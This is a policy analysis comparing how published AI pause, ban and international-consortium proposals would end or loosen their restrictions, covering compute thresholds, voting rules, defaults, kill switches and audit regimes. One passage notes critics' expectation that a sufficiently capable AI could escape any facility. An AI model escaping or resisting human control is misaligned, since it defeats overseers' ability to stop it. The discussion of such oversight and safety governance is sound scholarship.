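# Who Could End an AI Ban: Certifying Bodies and Exit Procedures in Published Pause and Prohibition Proposals

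## What it means to end an AI ban

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published proposals for banning the most powerful kinds of artificial intelligence, in the form of full treaty texts, policy plans and open letters. Most of the proposals describe their bans as temporary, to last until people can build such systems safely. Somebody would then have to declare that this condition had been met. An exit procedure is the set of steps by which a restriction on AI development ends or loosens, including who decides, on what evidence and by what vote.

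### What the proposals would restrict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that does substantially better than people at all of them. Neither term has a settled legal meaning. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a system as superintelligent once it exceeds human-level performance in "most or all domains". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, instead defines superintelligence in its draft binding clauses as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

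Nobody can test a system for such abilities before it exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they concede that no one can confidently predict this. Most drafters therefore limit the amount of arithmetic used in training, which inspectors can measure. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The MIRI team estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

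A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in FLOP, above which development is banned or supervised. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found thresholds for supervision between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, generally lower than those in existing legislation. They treat such thresholds as a first filter. More compute tends to go with more capability, and inspectors can find and count the chips because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Miotti's draft and the MIRI team's both set their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but the two limits can differ because the drafts count operations differently. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while the MIRI team uses either the raw total or the count converted to 16-bit equivalents, whichever is higher.

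### Why most of the bans are temporary

In the preamble to his treaty, Miotti writes that the creation of human-level AI or superintelligence "should only occur once the international community is confident" that people can control it and that governments have the necessary measures in place. He also acknowledges the benefits that advanced AI could bring. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial capabilities among the drawbacks of their own plan. They want a halt because they think alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, is far behind the work of making AI more powerful. A halt would give alignment researchers time to catch up and governments time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

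How long a pause would need to last is guesswork. The MIRI team think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also fall short, and they want governments to be ready for one lasting decades. That uncertainty is a reason to tie the end of the ban to a lifting condition rather than a date. A lifting condition is something that must be true before a restriction may end.

A proposal can present its ban as temporary but leave the conditions for lifting it out of the binding text. Scher and colleagues suggest several such conditions, including an alignment field with a years-long record of success, but only in the discussion that precedes their draft agreement. The draft's binding clauses give the agreement unlimited duration and no lifting condition, so governments that signed it would have no agreed test for ending the ban.

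### Four ways a ban can loosen

"Lifting the ban" can refer to any of four events, and a different person or body may control each.

- Ending the whole ban removes the prohibition for everyone. Miotti's treaty would let a future international agency lift the training limit if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence.
- Raising a limit keeps the prohibition and moves the line. A technical body in the MIRI draft could change the FLOP figure above which training is illegal, as long as no member of the governing council vetoed the change.
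- Granting a carve-out permits a particular activity while the general ban stays in place. The same technical body could allow a training run above the limit for, say, medical technology.
- Withdrawal is one state's departure from the treaty, which leaves the restriction in force for the others. A state could leave the MIRI agreement on twelve months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

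The boundaries between them are less firm than the list suggests. A limit raised far enough no longer forbids anything anyone wants to do, and enough exemptions have much the same effect. Withdrawal by a key state can also end a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles for an unlimited period, but the United States left in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the terms.

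A compute threshold can also loosen without anyone deciding to change it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP left unchanged for four years would allow systems that would have needed about 80 times as much compute at the start. For this reason, the drafters provide for lowering their thresholds, and the MIRI team would also ban much of the research that produces better algorithms. Keeping a compute ban equally strict takes regular action, so the ban will gradually loosen if the body responsible for it cannot agree on anything.

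### Six questions for any exit procedure

Six questions bring out how a proposal would end its ban, or show that its authors left the matter open.

1. Who decides? The certifying body is the person or institution with the power to declare that a lifting condition is met.
2. Who advises the certifying body, and must it follow the advice?
3. What evidence does it need?
4. What is the decision rule, the method that turns its members' views into a decision?
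5. What is the default, the state of affairs that remains in force if it reaches no decision?
6. Can it reverse a decision to lift?

The question of evidence is the hardest to settle in a treaty clause. Many proposals rely on evaluations, which test what a model can do. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers consider these tests immature because rewording a prompt can change the results considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that runs such tests, has said that they cannot yet be used to certify a system as safe. The review also discusses researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability probably poses little risk of that kind, whereas a model that passes may or may not be dangerous.

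That asymmetry helps a regulator check a weak system, but it does little for a body deciding whether to permit superintelligence, which would have the dangerous abilities by definition. The evidence would have to show that people could control it anyway. In an earlier paper, Miotti and Akash Wasil put the burden on developers to offer affirmative evidence of safety. Ideally a developer would prove that it understood how its system reaches conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil accept that no developer can do this yet. A requirement for "compelling evidence" therefore leaves nearly everything to the judgement of the body that must be convinced.

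### Five members, four votes for lifting

If four members of a five-member certifying body vote to lift a ban and one votes to keep it, the ban ends under a majority rule, which requires three votes, or a three-quarters rule, which requires four. The ban stays in place under a consensus rule, which lets any voting member block a decision by objecting.

Suppose first that the ban continues unless the body ends it. The four members can end it under the majority and three-quarters rules. Under consensus, the fifth member can keep the ban in place indefinitely by objecting.

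If the ban instead lapses on a fixed date unless the body renews it, the members vote on renewal. Only one member supports renewal, so the ban ends under all three rules.

| Decision rule | Ban continues unless ended: result | Fewest members who can end it | Ban lapses unless renewed: result | Fewest members who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Ends | 3 | Ends | 3 |
| Three-quarters | Ends | 4 | Ends | 2 |
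| Consensus | Continues | 5 | Ends | 1 |

The default matters more as the voting rule gets stricter, as shown in the columns that count the fewest members. Under simple majority, three members can end the ban whether it continues by default or needs renewal. Consensus is the most protective rule if the ban continues by default. It is the least protective if the ban needs renewal, because a single member can end the ban by refusing to renew it, even if the other four want to keep it. If a proposal promises decisions "by consensus" but omits the default, readers can't tell how easily the ban could end.

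The MIRI draft agreement contains both defaults. A change to the rules fails if the governing council cannot reach consensus. In an emergency, however, the head of the technical body may immediately tighten or loosen a threshold, and that change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The decision rule also affects whether a decision to lift the ban can be reversed. Suppose all five members agree to end the ban, and an accident then changes four members' minds. If reimposing the ban requires consensus, as lifting it did, the fifth member can block it.

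Voting quickly to reinstate a ban may not undo the effects of lifting it. Scher and colleagues note that once developers have released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, governments cannot feasibly stop people from using it. They add that a ban on training no longer suffices for models that are dangerous merely to run, and that governments would need more invasive controls on everyday use. Lifting a compute limit for a year could leave behind systems that people can still use after the year ends.

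### The two organs that drafters copy

The AI drafts borrow many of their institutions and procedures from nuclear and chemical arms control. Miotti draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI team model their governing council on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. They take the name "Executive Council" and much else from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

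The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Under the agency's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in atomic technology, plus the leading state in each listed region that has none of the ten. The General Conference of all member states elects the other 22. Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. Decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, except that the budget and any category of decisions the Board chooses need two-thirds. The quorum is two-thirds of the Board, or 24 governors, so 13 states can carry a simple-majority decision if only 24 governors attend and all vote.

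Enlarging the IAEA's Board of Governors has proved much harder than outvoting one of its members. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to raise the number of seats to 43, but it takes effect only once two-thirds of all member states have accepted it. In a 2024 leaflet, the agency's legal office was still urging governments to do so. The number of acceptances needed keeps growing as new states join.

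The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* sets up an Executive Council of 41 states, which the full Conference of the parties elects for two-year terms. A fixed formula divides the seats among regions, and some of each region's seats normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries. Decisions on substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. On the IAEA's Board, an absent state is not counted. Questions of procedure need a simple majority of all members, or 21 votes. A Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts gives advice but has no vote.

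Members of the larger Conference should seek consensus on matters of substance. If they fail, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours and tries to bring about consensus, after which two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Council members have also generally been guided by consensus in practice, according to the *Executive Council* page of the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the Convention. But they know that a vote is available and that a lone objector cannot block a decision indefinitely.

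The MIRI draft copies the organs but not these voting rules. Its council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would need consensus for all its own decisions. The difference is greatest for challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects another of cheating. Under the chemical weapons rules, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, 31 of 41 states, vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, it goes ahead only if the council approves it by consensus, so either founding member could block one.

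Neither the OPCW's Executive Council nor the IAEA's Board of Governors offers a model for ending a ban. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the Executive Council powers over compliance, the draft budget and inspection agreements, but no power to end the prohibition of chemical weapons, which has unlimited duration. The IAEA's Board oversees a technology that the agency exists to promote for peaceful use. A proposal that used either body for a temporary AI ban would have to write its own exit procedure.

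## Multinational AGI consortium plans

Some proposals would exempt one laboratory from the ban, put it under international control and ask it to find a safe way of building advanced AI. Whoever runs that laboratory would have a large say in when the dangerous work may go ahead. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out the idea in a short paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Miotti also helped draft the compute-cap treaty of the same year. The campaign group ControlAI includes a joint laboratory in its plan, *A Narrow Path*.

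### One laboratory and a ban on everyone else

MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models above a set limit on computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. An international treaty would create the consortium, perhaps with the United States and China as its champions, and the founders would have to promise early on that every other country could join. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger training runs. They would also track advanced chips and stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans or detects fraud.

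The three authors prefer a monopoly to letting companies build AI systems that governments then inspect, because they think inspection would come too late. A system might improve quickly during training, so it could already be dangerous by the time an auditor examined the finished model. They want people to be able to abort a training run at the first sign of dangerous abilities, and they think this requires constant oversight inside a single, tightly controlled facility.

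Any state could join the moratorium and share in the benefits, but only selected scientists would have access to the advanced research. They would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", work in separate compartments, and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. After leaving, they would be barred from similar AI projects. The facility's systems would not be connected to the internet, and its site would be somewhere neutral. The proposal suggests Singapore.

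In practice the FLOP figure would mark where the consortium's monopoly begins, and Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it as algorithms improved.

### From existing models to general ones

The consortium would approach more powerful AI in stages.

1. Researchers begin with the largest models that already exist (GPT-4 was the example in 2023) and look for variants that people can interpret and keep within known limits.
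2. They aim for models that match existing capabilities and are "provably safe".
3. If they succeed, they slowly build more capable ones. If they cannot prove safety, they stop and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs before they start again.
4. Their early products are narrow systems for scientific problems, for example in medicine, and member states share the results after a safety check.
5. Once AI has automated research in such narrow fields, the consortium may move on to powerful general-purpose systems, provided that its systems "are deemed to be sufficiently safe".

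The standard requires models no better than today's to be provably safe, but it requires only sufficient safety for the move to general-purpose AI, a far more dangerous step. The two phrases may be intended to mean the same thing. But outsiders can check a proof, while someone has to judge how much safety is sufficient.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who would make that judgment. They use "deemed" without saying by whom, and they do the same at the other checkpoints, where outputs "have to be verified" before release and research "should be thoroughly vetted" before the consortium shares it. They describe no council, director, voting rule or test that a model must pass. They give more detail on hiring, listing expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international representation as criteria for choosing researchers. The closest they come to naming a judge is a passing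 reference to "a monitoring agency", which would make sure that the consortium followed the best safety techniques. They do not say who would staff that agency or whether it could halt a training run.

The plan answers one of the six questions by making stopping the default. If MAGIC's researchers cannot prove a model safe, they build nothing further, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue. The rule is strict as written, but it works only if someone is willing to announce that the proof has failed.

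The paper acknowledges that it does not discuss whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would be needed to enforce one. It presents MAGIC as one possible scenario and says that other institutions, such as an auditing body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could work alongside it. The paper also omits how decisions would be made inside the consortium, and its caveats, which concern the ban on outsiders, do not mention this gap.

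The moratorium on everyone else has no end point either. The five steps set out when MAGIC may go further, but the paper includes no stage at which a company or university could train large models again. If the whole sequence succeeded, member states would deploy the consortium's general-purpose systems and share the profits.

### The builder as judge

If no outside body certifies safety, the consortium that builds the systems also decides whether they are safe enough for it to build more powerful ones.

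Companies that test their own models have the same conflict of interest, but rival laboratories can partly correct for it by finding similar faults in similar models, and former employees can by talking about their work. MAGIC's design would remove most of these checks. Nobody else could legally train a comparable model, so no outside scientist could repeat the consortium's experiments. Its researchers would see only their own part of the work and would risk prison for describing it. A member state without access to the inner research would have to rely on the consortium's own report that a proof had succeeded.

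Hausenloy and colleagues support this secrecy because they worry that leaked methods for getting the same ability out of a smaller black-box model (one whose inner workings nobody understands) could also make the largest existing models much more powerful. The consortium would therefore have to withhold some of the research that outsiders would need to check its claims.

The consortium would have no competitors, so it could pause for a year without losing its market, an advantage over a company that tests its own products. The authors argue that competition rewards unsafe systems, because connecting a model to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it more attractive to customers. But the consortium would still be under pressure to find its systems safe, because its staff would have joined to build advanced AI and its member states would have joined for medical breakthroughs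 and a share of what the authors call "enormous economic value".

Hausenloy and colleagues also consider replacing the single facility with a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each free to choose its own scientific direction. They suggest this to address slow progress under centralisation, but accept that it would make security harder. Laboratories with separate leadership could also test one another's safety claims, though the proposal does not give them this role.

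### Too dangerous for a company, too dangerous for a consortium

Some supporters of a compute cap object to exempting a consortium. The cap rests on the claim that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, which applies equally to a company, an army and an international organisation. If the limit is low enough to exceed harmlessly, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and if it is high enough that exceeding it might be disastrous, the consortium should not exceed it either.

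The objection is also political. Governments might accept that a line is too dangerous for anyone to cross, but they are less likely to accept an exception for a body they do not control.

One possible defence of MAGIC is that the consortium would not do what the ban forbids others to do, because it would restrict the training of black-box models and look for designs whose behaviour has known bounds. This defence depends on research that has yet to succeed. The MAGIC paper admits that it lacks substantial empirical evidence for safer architectures and relies on a theoretical possibility. It argues that safe general intelligence is possible in principle because human beings are human-level systems that have not caused human extinction.

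They could also say that much of the danger comes from the conditions in which companies work. A laboratory with no rivals, no internet connection and tight control of its models would be less likely to rush a release or have a model stolen. This will not persuade critics who expect a sufficiently capable AI to escape any facility. A careful monopoly greatly reduces the risk if it comes mainly from haste, theft and misuse, but may only delay disaster if the main risk is the system itself.

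A complete ban also might not last, because states would join MAGIC partly to share its discoveries, and without that reward some might leave and build AI alone. Neither side offers evidence on whether an exemption would make governments more or less willing to accept a moratorium.

The stopping rule is probably MAGIC's best answer to its critics, because a consortium that halts whenever it cannot prove safety will not knowingly build the system they fear. But the paper lets only the consortium apply that rule to itself, so the objection is harder to answer than it would be if the proofs went to an independent body.

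### How Intelsat weighted its votes

Later proposals supplied some of the missing institutional detail. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposed Intelsat as a template. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites.

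The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) set Intelsat's first voting rules. Each member paid a percentage of the system's cost, called its quota, and had the same percentage of the votes. The United States started with 61.0%, the United Kingdom with 8.4%, France and West Germany with 6.1% each, Canada with 3.75%, Australia with 2.75% and Japan with 2.0%. Twelve other European signatories shared the rest. Forethought gives the first American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex has 61.0%. The quotas followed estimates of international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, also counted, which raised the American quota.

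The governing committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary business, so the United States could decide it alone. On fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, a proposal needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more. In 1964 that came to 73.5 votes. The other members together had 39.0, so neither they nor the United States could pass a listed matter alone.

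If the committee had not agreed within sixty days on certain matters needed to get the first satellites working, the number of extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5.

| Members voting with the United States | Their combined votes | Enough at first (12.5 needed)? | Enough after sixty days (8.5 needed)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
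| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

Britain's vote alone was a tenth of a point short of the lower threshold. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly enough, so after sixty days the United States could overrule all fifteen European members with their help. Forethought explains that the lower threshold was meant to prevent a permanent European veto, and that American negotiators had insisted on including the three countries in the talks as a counterweight to Europe. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

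New members could join, which reduced everyone's share in proportion, but newcomers' original quotas could not total more than 17%, so the United States would keep at least 50.6%. This arrangement was temporary, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system.

Intelsat also had a builder-as-judge problem. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private American company, managed the design and construction of the satellites. It was also the American signatory, which gave it the largest vote on the committee. The treaty dealt with this by requiring the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000 and by listing COMSAT's pay as manager among the fourteen matters, so COMSAT could not set its own fee without the support of other members.

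That check works for money because other members can look at the bill. The committee never had to certify that a satellite was safe for humanity, and if it chose the wrong type, the members lost part of their investment. Forethought acknowledges that the stakes would be higher with AGI and its military uses more important. The short life of the interim rules also matters more for AI than for satellites. The United States accepted a smaller share later in exchange for control during the early years, when the committee would choose the technology. In an AGI project, the members might decide during those years whether to build a system they cannot undo.

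### An Intelsat for AGI

The 2025 report left others to settle the membership, the vote shares and which voting majorities to require. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes all three and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Its author presents it as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Under the plan, member states would build AGI rather than pause its development. The plan defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Member states would finance training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually superintelligence. The author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but in return, a single project far ahead of its rivals could slow down or stop at critical moments.

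The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy in, and the plan encourages China to do so. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could invest but would have no votes.

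Members vote in proportion to their equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. According to the plan's summary, they also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which would be six of the nine. The draft treaty omits the second requirement, and this could change who controls the project.

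If the two-thirds is a share of all equity, the nine founders' combined 67% is just enough to pass a major decision when they all agree. If it is a share of the votes members can cast, the United States could pass every major decision alone before any later investor buys in. At that point, the founders' equity and the 10% reserved for cooperating countries total 77 points, and the American 52 points are 67.5% of them. The United States could also do this later if companies, which have no votes, bought at least 22 of the 23 points on sale. Only the founders' requirement would prevent this, and a treaty based on Forethought's draft would need to restore it.

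The United States could approve the training of a larger model with its 52% of the votes, because the draft does not list such training as a major decision. The listed decisions include the choice of contractor, limits on the values that developers may give the AI, the release of a model's weights and the date of deployment. All development must also follow a responsible scaling policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. AI companies publish policies of this kind to tie more powerful models to stronger safeguards. A strict policy would limit what a simple majority could do, but the draft does not say what the policy must contain or who would decide whether the project had complied with it.

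Member countries could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with its approval and under oversight to verify that the models would not gain a meaningful ability to automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. These approvals are not on the list of major decisions either, and the project may change the limit as algorithms improve.

The plan would back up its voting rules by placing half of the project's data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. A founder with 2% of the votes might have more influence through its kill switch than through its vote, but the plan does not make clear whether one country could shut down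 a data centre on its own.

The draft gives an expert committee one decision to make. If members disagree about whether AGI has arrived, the committee settles the question. Its answer can affect when permanent arrangements must replace the interim ones, because the deadline is five years after AGI's development or 2045, whichever comes first. The treaty also defines a safe model as one that developers have tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and that cannot help anyone carry out a catastrophic attack. The committee has no role in deciding whether a model meets that definition.

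In this plan, one or more companies would do the work under contract, and a separate board of governors from the larger investing countries would oversee and judge it. The governments on the board would own shares in the project and take part of its profits. They would be better placed than MAGIC's staff to reject unsafe work, but doing so would reduce their returns.

### Giving a minority the power to stop

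The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, models its institutions on the European Coal and Steel Community, which ran the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours from 1952. Its central body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, would concentrate most of the world's advanced AI computing in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. The strategy cites MAGIC as a forerunner.

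Any willing state could join. The author expects France, the United Kingdom and other European countries to be the most likely initiators, perhaps with only a few members at first, and hopes that the United States and China would follow. Unlike Forethought's plan, the proposal has no table of vote shares. It borrows the Community's division of powers. The Community's High Authority, an executive independent of national governments, could act quickly. A Council of Ministers from the member states could constrain it on important decisions, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. As in the Community, the member states would appoint the new organisation's leaders for fixed terms.

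The executive would supervise all AI research above a compute threshold that would fall as algorithms improved. It would therefore decide when a more capable system could go ahead, subject to any limits the member states imposed. The proposal does not specify what evidence of safety the executive would need or what majority could overrule a refusal.

The rules for stopping are more definite. A sufficiently large minority of member states could vote to pause AI progress against the executive's wishes. Members would also have remote off-switches for the computing centres. The suggested threshold for using them is about 30% of members, though the right figure could be higher, even above half. A low threshold makes it hard for a majority to protect a dangerous project, while still preventing one or two states from shutting everything down. As a last resort, states with the means could attack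 the facilities, which the plan puts in remote places partly for that reason.

Of the designs compared here, this one goes furthest in separating the power to build from the power to stop. MAGIC leaves both with the consortium. In Intelsat, a minority of allies could refuse an important decision, but the refusal had less force after sixty days. Under this design, a minority could halt work at any time without proving that a system was dangerous. The risk is that it could do so for reasons unrelated to safety. With ten members, a 30% rule would let any three halt the work, even if they only wanted a larger share of the computing power.

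The strategy contains no procedure for ending a pause. If a majority could vote to resume but 30% of members could still trigger the off-switches, the minority that had paused the machines could shut them down again. A pause would then last until more than 70% of members were willing to leave the machines running, which is a stricter test than any voting rule in the proposal.

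## Draft treaties built on thresholds and audits

A consortium such as MAGIC would judge its own work. Four drafts published between 2023 and 2025 instead begin with limits that would bind every developer, which raises the question of who could later change them. Two rely mainly on compute thresholds, and the other two on assessments of how dangerous a system is.

### A compute cap and an agency still to come

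Miotti's treaty has two compute thresholds. A developer above the Danger Threshold, 10²¹ FLOP, must show that it follows appropriate safeguards, such as information security, probabilistic risk assessment and third-party audits. Above the Moratorium Threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, states must prohibit both civilian and military AI systems. The prohibition also covers deploying, transferring, possessing and using these systems, so it would apply to models trained before the treaty. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and regulates the models above it without forbidding them. European governments that joined the treaty would have to withdraw products that they now regulate, and companies would have reason to ask for a higher threshold from the first day.

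The treaty creates only one body, a conference of the member states that meets in Geneva at least once a year. Article VI requires the members to negotiate in good faith over an international agency to verify compliance, but sets no deadline. In the meantime, states would report suspected dangerous projects to the United Nations Security Council.

Only that future agency would clearly have the power to change the thresholds. The annual conference may review the Moratorium Threshold and discuss changes, but no article expressly lets it adopt one. Article VI makes the agency responsible for "adjusting" both thresholds, so it could raise or lower them, although Miotti, summarizing the treaty, expects them to fall as algorithms improve. Until the agency exists, the limit would probably stay at 10²⁴ FLOP and allow more capable models as algorithms improve. The draft also has no amendment clause,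 so members who wanted a different figure would have to rely on general treaty law, under which an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

Neither the conference nor the agency has a voting rule. The treaty would take effect sixty days after the second state ratified it, so the conference might begin with two members. In that case, a majority and a consensus would both require two votes, so the lack of a rule would matter little until a third state joined. The members would then have to agree on a voting rule already knowing which of them wanted higher thresholds.

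The "compelling evidence" clause creates the same conflict of interest as in MAGIC. The agency would have to show that it could itself build such systems safely, so it would do the research on controlling them, decide whether its own evidence was compelling, and then build the system.

The agency might also be unable to gather the evidence. The articles require states to prohibit everything above 10²⁴ FLOP and do not exempt the agency. Read literally, they would require the agency to establish that it could safely build a superintelligence without training a system above the cap. *Taking control* (2023), a policy report by Miotti and Akash Wasil, recommends MAGIC alongside global limits on compute, so Miotti may have intended an exempt laboratory. But only the articles would bind governments, and a government that opposed a large experiment could point to the missing exemption.

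Lifting the compute cap would not make AGI legal, because Article II separately requires states to prohibit human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, however little compute they need. Article VI lets the agency lift the Moratorium Threshold but does not mention this other ban. That may be a drafting slip, because the evidence the agency needs to lift the threshold is evidence about building human-level AI and superintelligence. But a state that wanted to keep the Article II ban could argue that the agency had lifted only the compute cap and that nobody had the authority to lift the ban. The treaty leaves disputes about its interpretation to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose, so no court would automatically settle the point.

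Leaving the treaty would be simpler. The withdrawal clause has the same "supreme interests" test as Scher and colleagues' draft but requires six months' notice instead of twelve. A government that failed to get the threshold raised at one annual conference could leave before the next.

### A ceiling for the joint laboratory

Miotti took some of his principles from the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a 2023 blueprint by Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty with two compute thresholds. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory would also study AI safety and the alignment problem, and the treaty would set up an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission.

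The two treaties would treat the same training run quite differently.

| Size of training run | Miotti's treaty | Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Legal with safeguards | Below both lines |
| 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Legal with safeguards | Joint laboratory only |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Illegal | Joint laboratory only |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Illegal | Illegal |

Bilge's version avoids the evidence problem in Miotti's. The joint laboratory could train systems up to 25 times larger than Miotti's cap and learn from them whether its control methods still worked as models grew. This ceiling would be fixed, so nobody would have to trust the laboratory to stop.

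Scholefield and colleagues call the prohibition above that ceiling unconditional and describe no condition for lifting it. Even if a laboratory's researchers found a reliable way to control a far more powerful system, the member states would have to agree on a new rule before anyone could use the method at full scale.

The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes similar institutions: global compute thresholds, a collaborative safety laboratory and a commission to monitor compliance. It calls for a procedure to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, but includes none for raising them. If the treaty's upper threshold fell by a factor of three each year, the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, it would be about 9 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. That is below the cap in Miotti's first draft, but a system trained with that much compute would by then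 be about as capable as one trained at the treaty's original upper threshold three years earlier.

A procedure that can only tighten the limit has a political advantage, because nobody can lobby the commission for a higher limit if it has no authority to grant one. But if safety research succeeds, or if governments decide that they set the limit too low, their only options would be to renegotiate the treaty, which one reluctant state might delay for years, or to withdraw from it.

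They may well decide that the limit is wrong, because drafters disagree about where it belongs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set compute thresholds, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the figure open. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that thousandfold range equals more than six years of progress. Governments that far apart on where a ban should begin are unlikely to agree easily on when to raise the threshold.

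### Auditors with the power to pause

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on human extinction risks, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues described its provisions in a 2025 paper. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to stop developing any AI system that came too close to escaping human control. The treaty would not halt any development on the day it took effect, and its compute threshold only determines which models auditors must examine.

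The audits would fall mainly to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up since 2023 to test advanced models. An institute would have more access than an ordinary customer and, depending on the test, could inspect a model's weights and internal activity or train the model further to see what abilities this brought out. It would repeat the evaluations during development, at intervals it chose. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and risk management procedures. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the states would have to make sure that development paused.

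Scholefield and colleagues describe the deciding body as an international network of institutes, and list institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China had no official national institute at the time, but researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together performed the same functions. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* requires the network to include China. Neither work proposes a number of seats, a chair or a voting rule.

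In practice, the institute in the developer's own country would have the most influence. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so the others would have to accept its results. The states parties also bear final responsibility for enforcing a pause. If the American institute thought a Californian model was acceptable and the British institute disagreed, the British would be relying on American tests and on the American government to stop an American company.

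The proposal does not settle such a disagreement. Letting any institute order a pause would stop the model, while letting the home institute decide would allow it to continue. Under majority rule, the outcome would depend on the other members, most of which had never examined the model.

There is a similar gap when a single institute is undecided. Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Their next sentence shifts that burden to the institutes by making a pause depend on their determining that the risk is unacceptable. An institute that has seen some worrying results but cannot tell what they mean has done neither, so work stops under the first sentence and continues under the second. Given how immature the tests are, this could be the most common case.

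The paper has no procedure for ending a pause. Presumably the developer would change the model or its safeguards and return to the institute. It is unclear whether the same institute would decide, whether others could object, or whether the developer could restart without permission if the institute never replied.

Each pause applies to a particular model, so the institutes would decide case by case, and the treaty would never need a single vote on whether humanity was ready for AGI. A decision about one model can rest on tests of that model, and a mistake need not allow every other model to proceed. But this approach also makes a general loosening harder to see. The institutes would set and revise the compute threshold and choose how to calculate it. If they raised it tenfold, every model between the old threshold and the new one would be exempt from mandatory audits, although no institute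 had found any of those models safe and no government had voted on the change.

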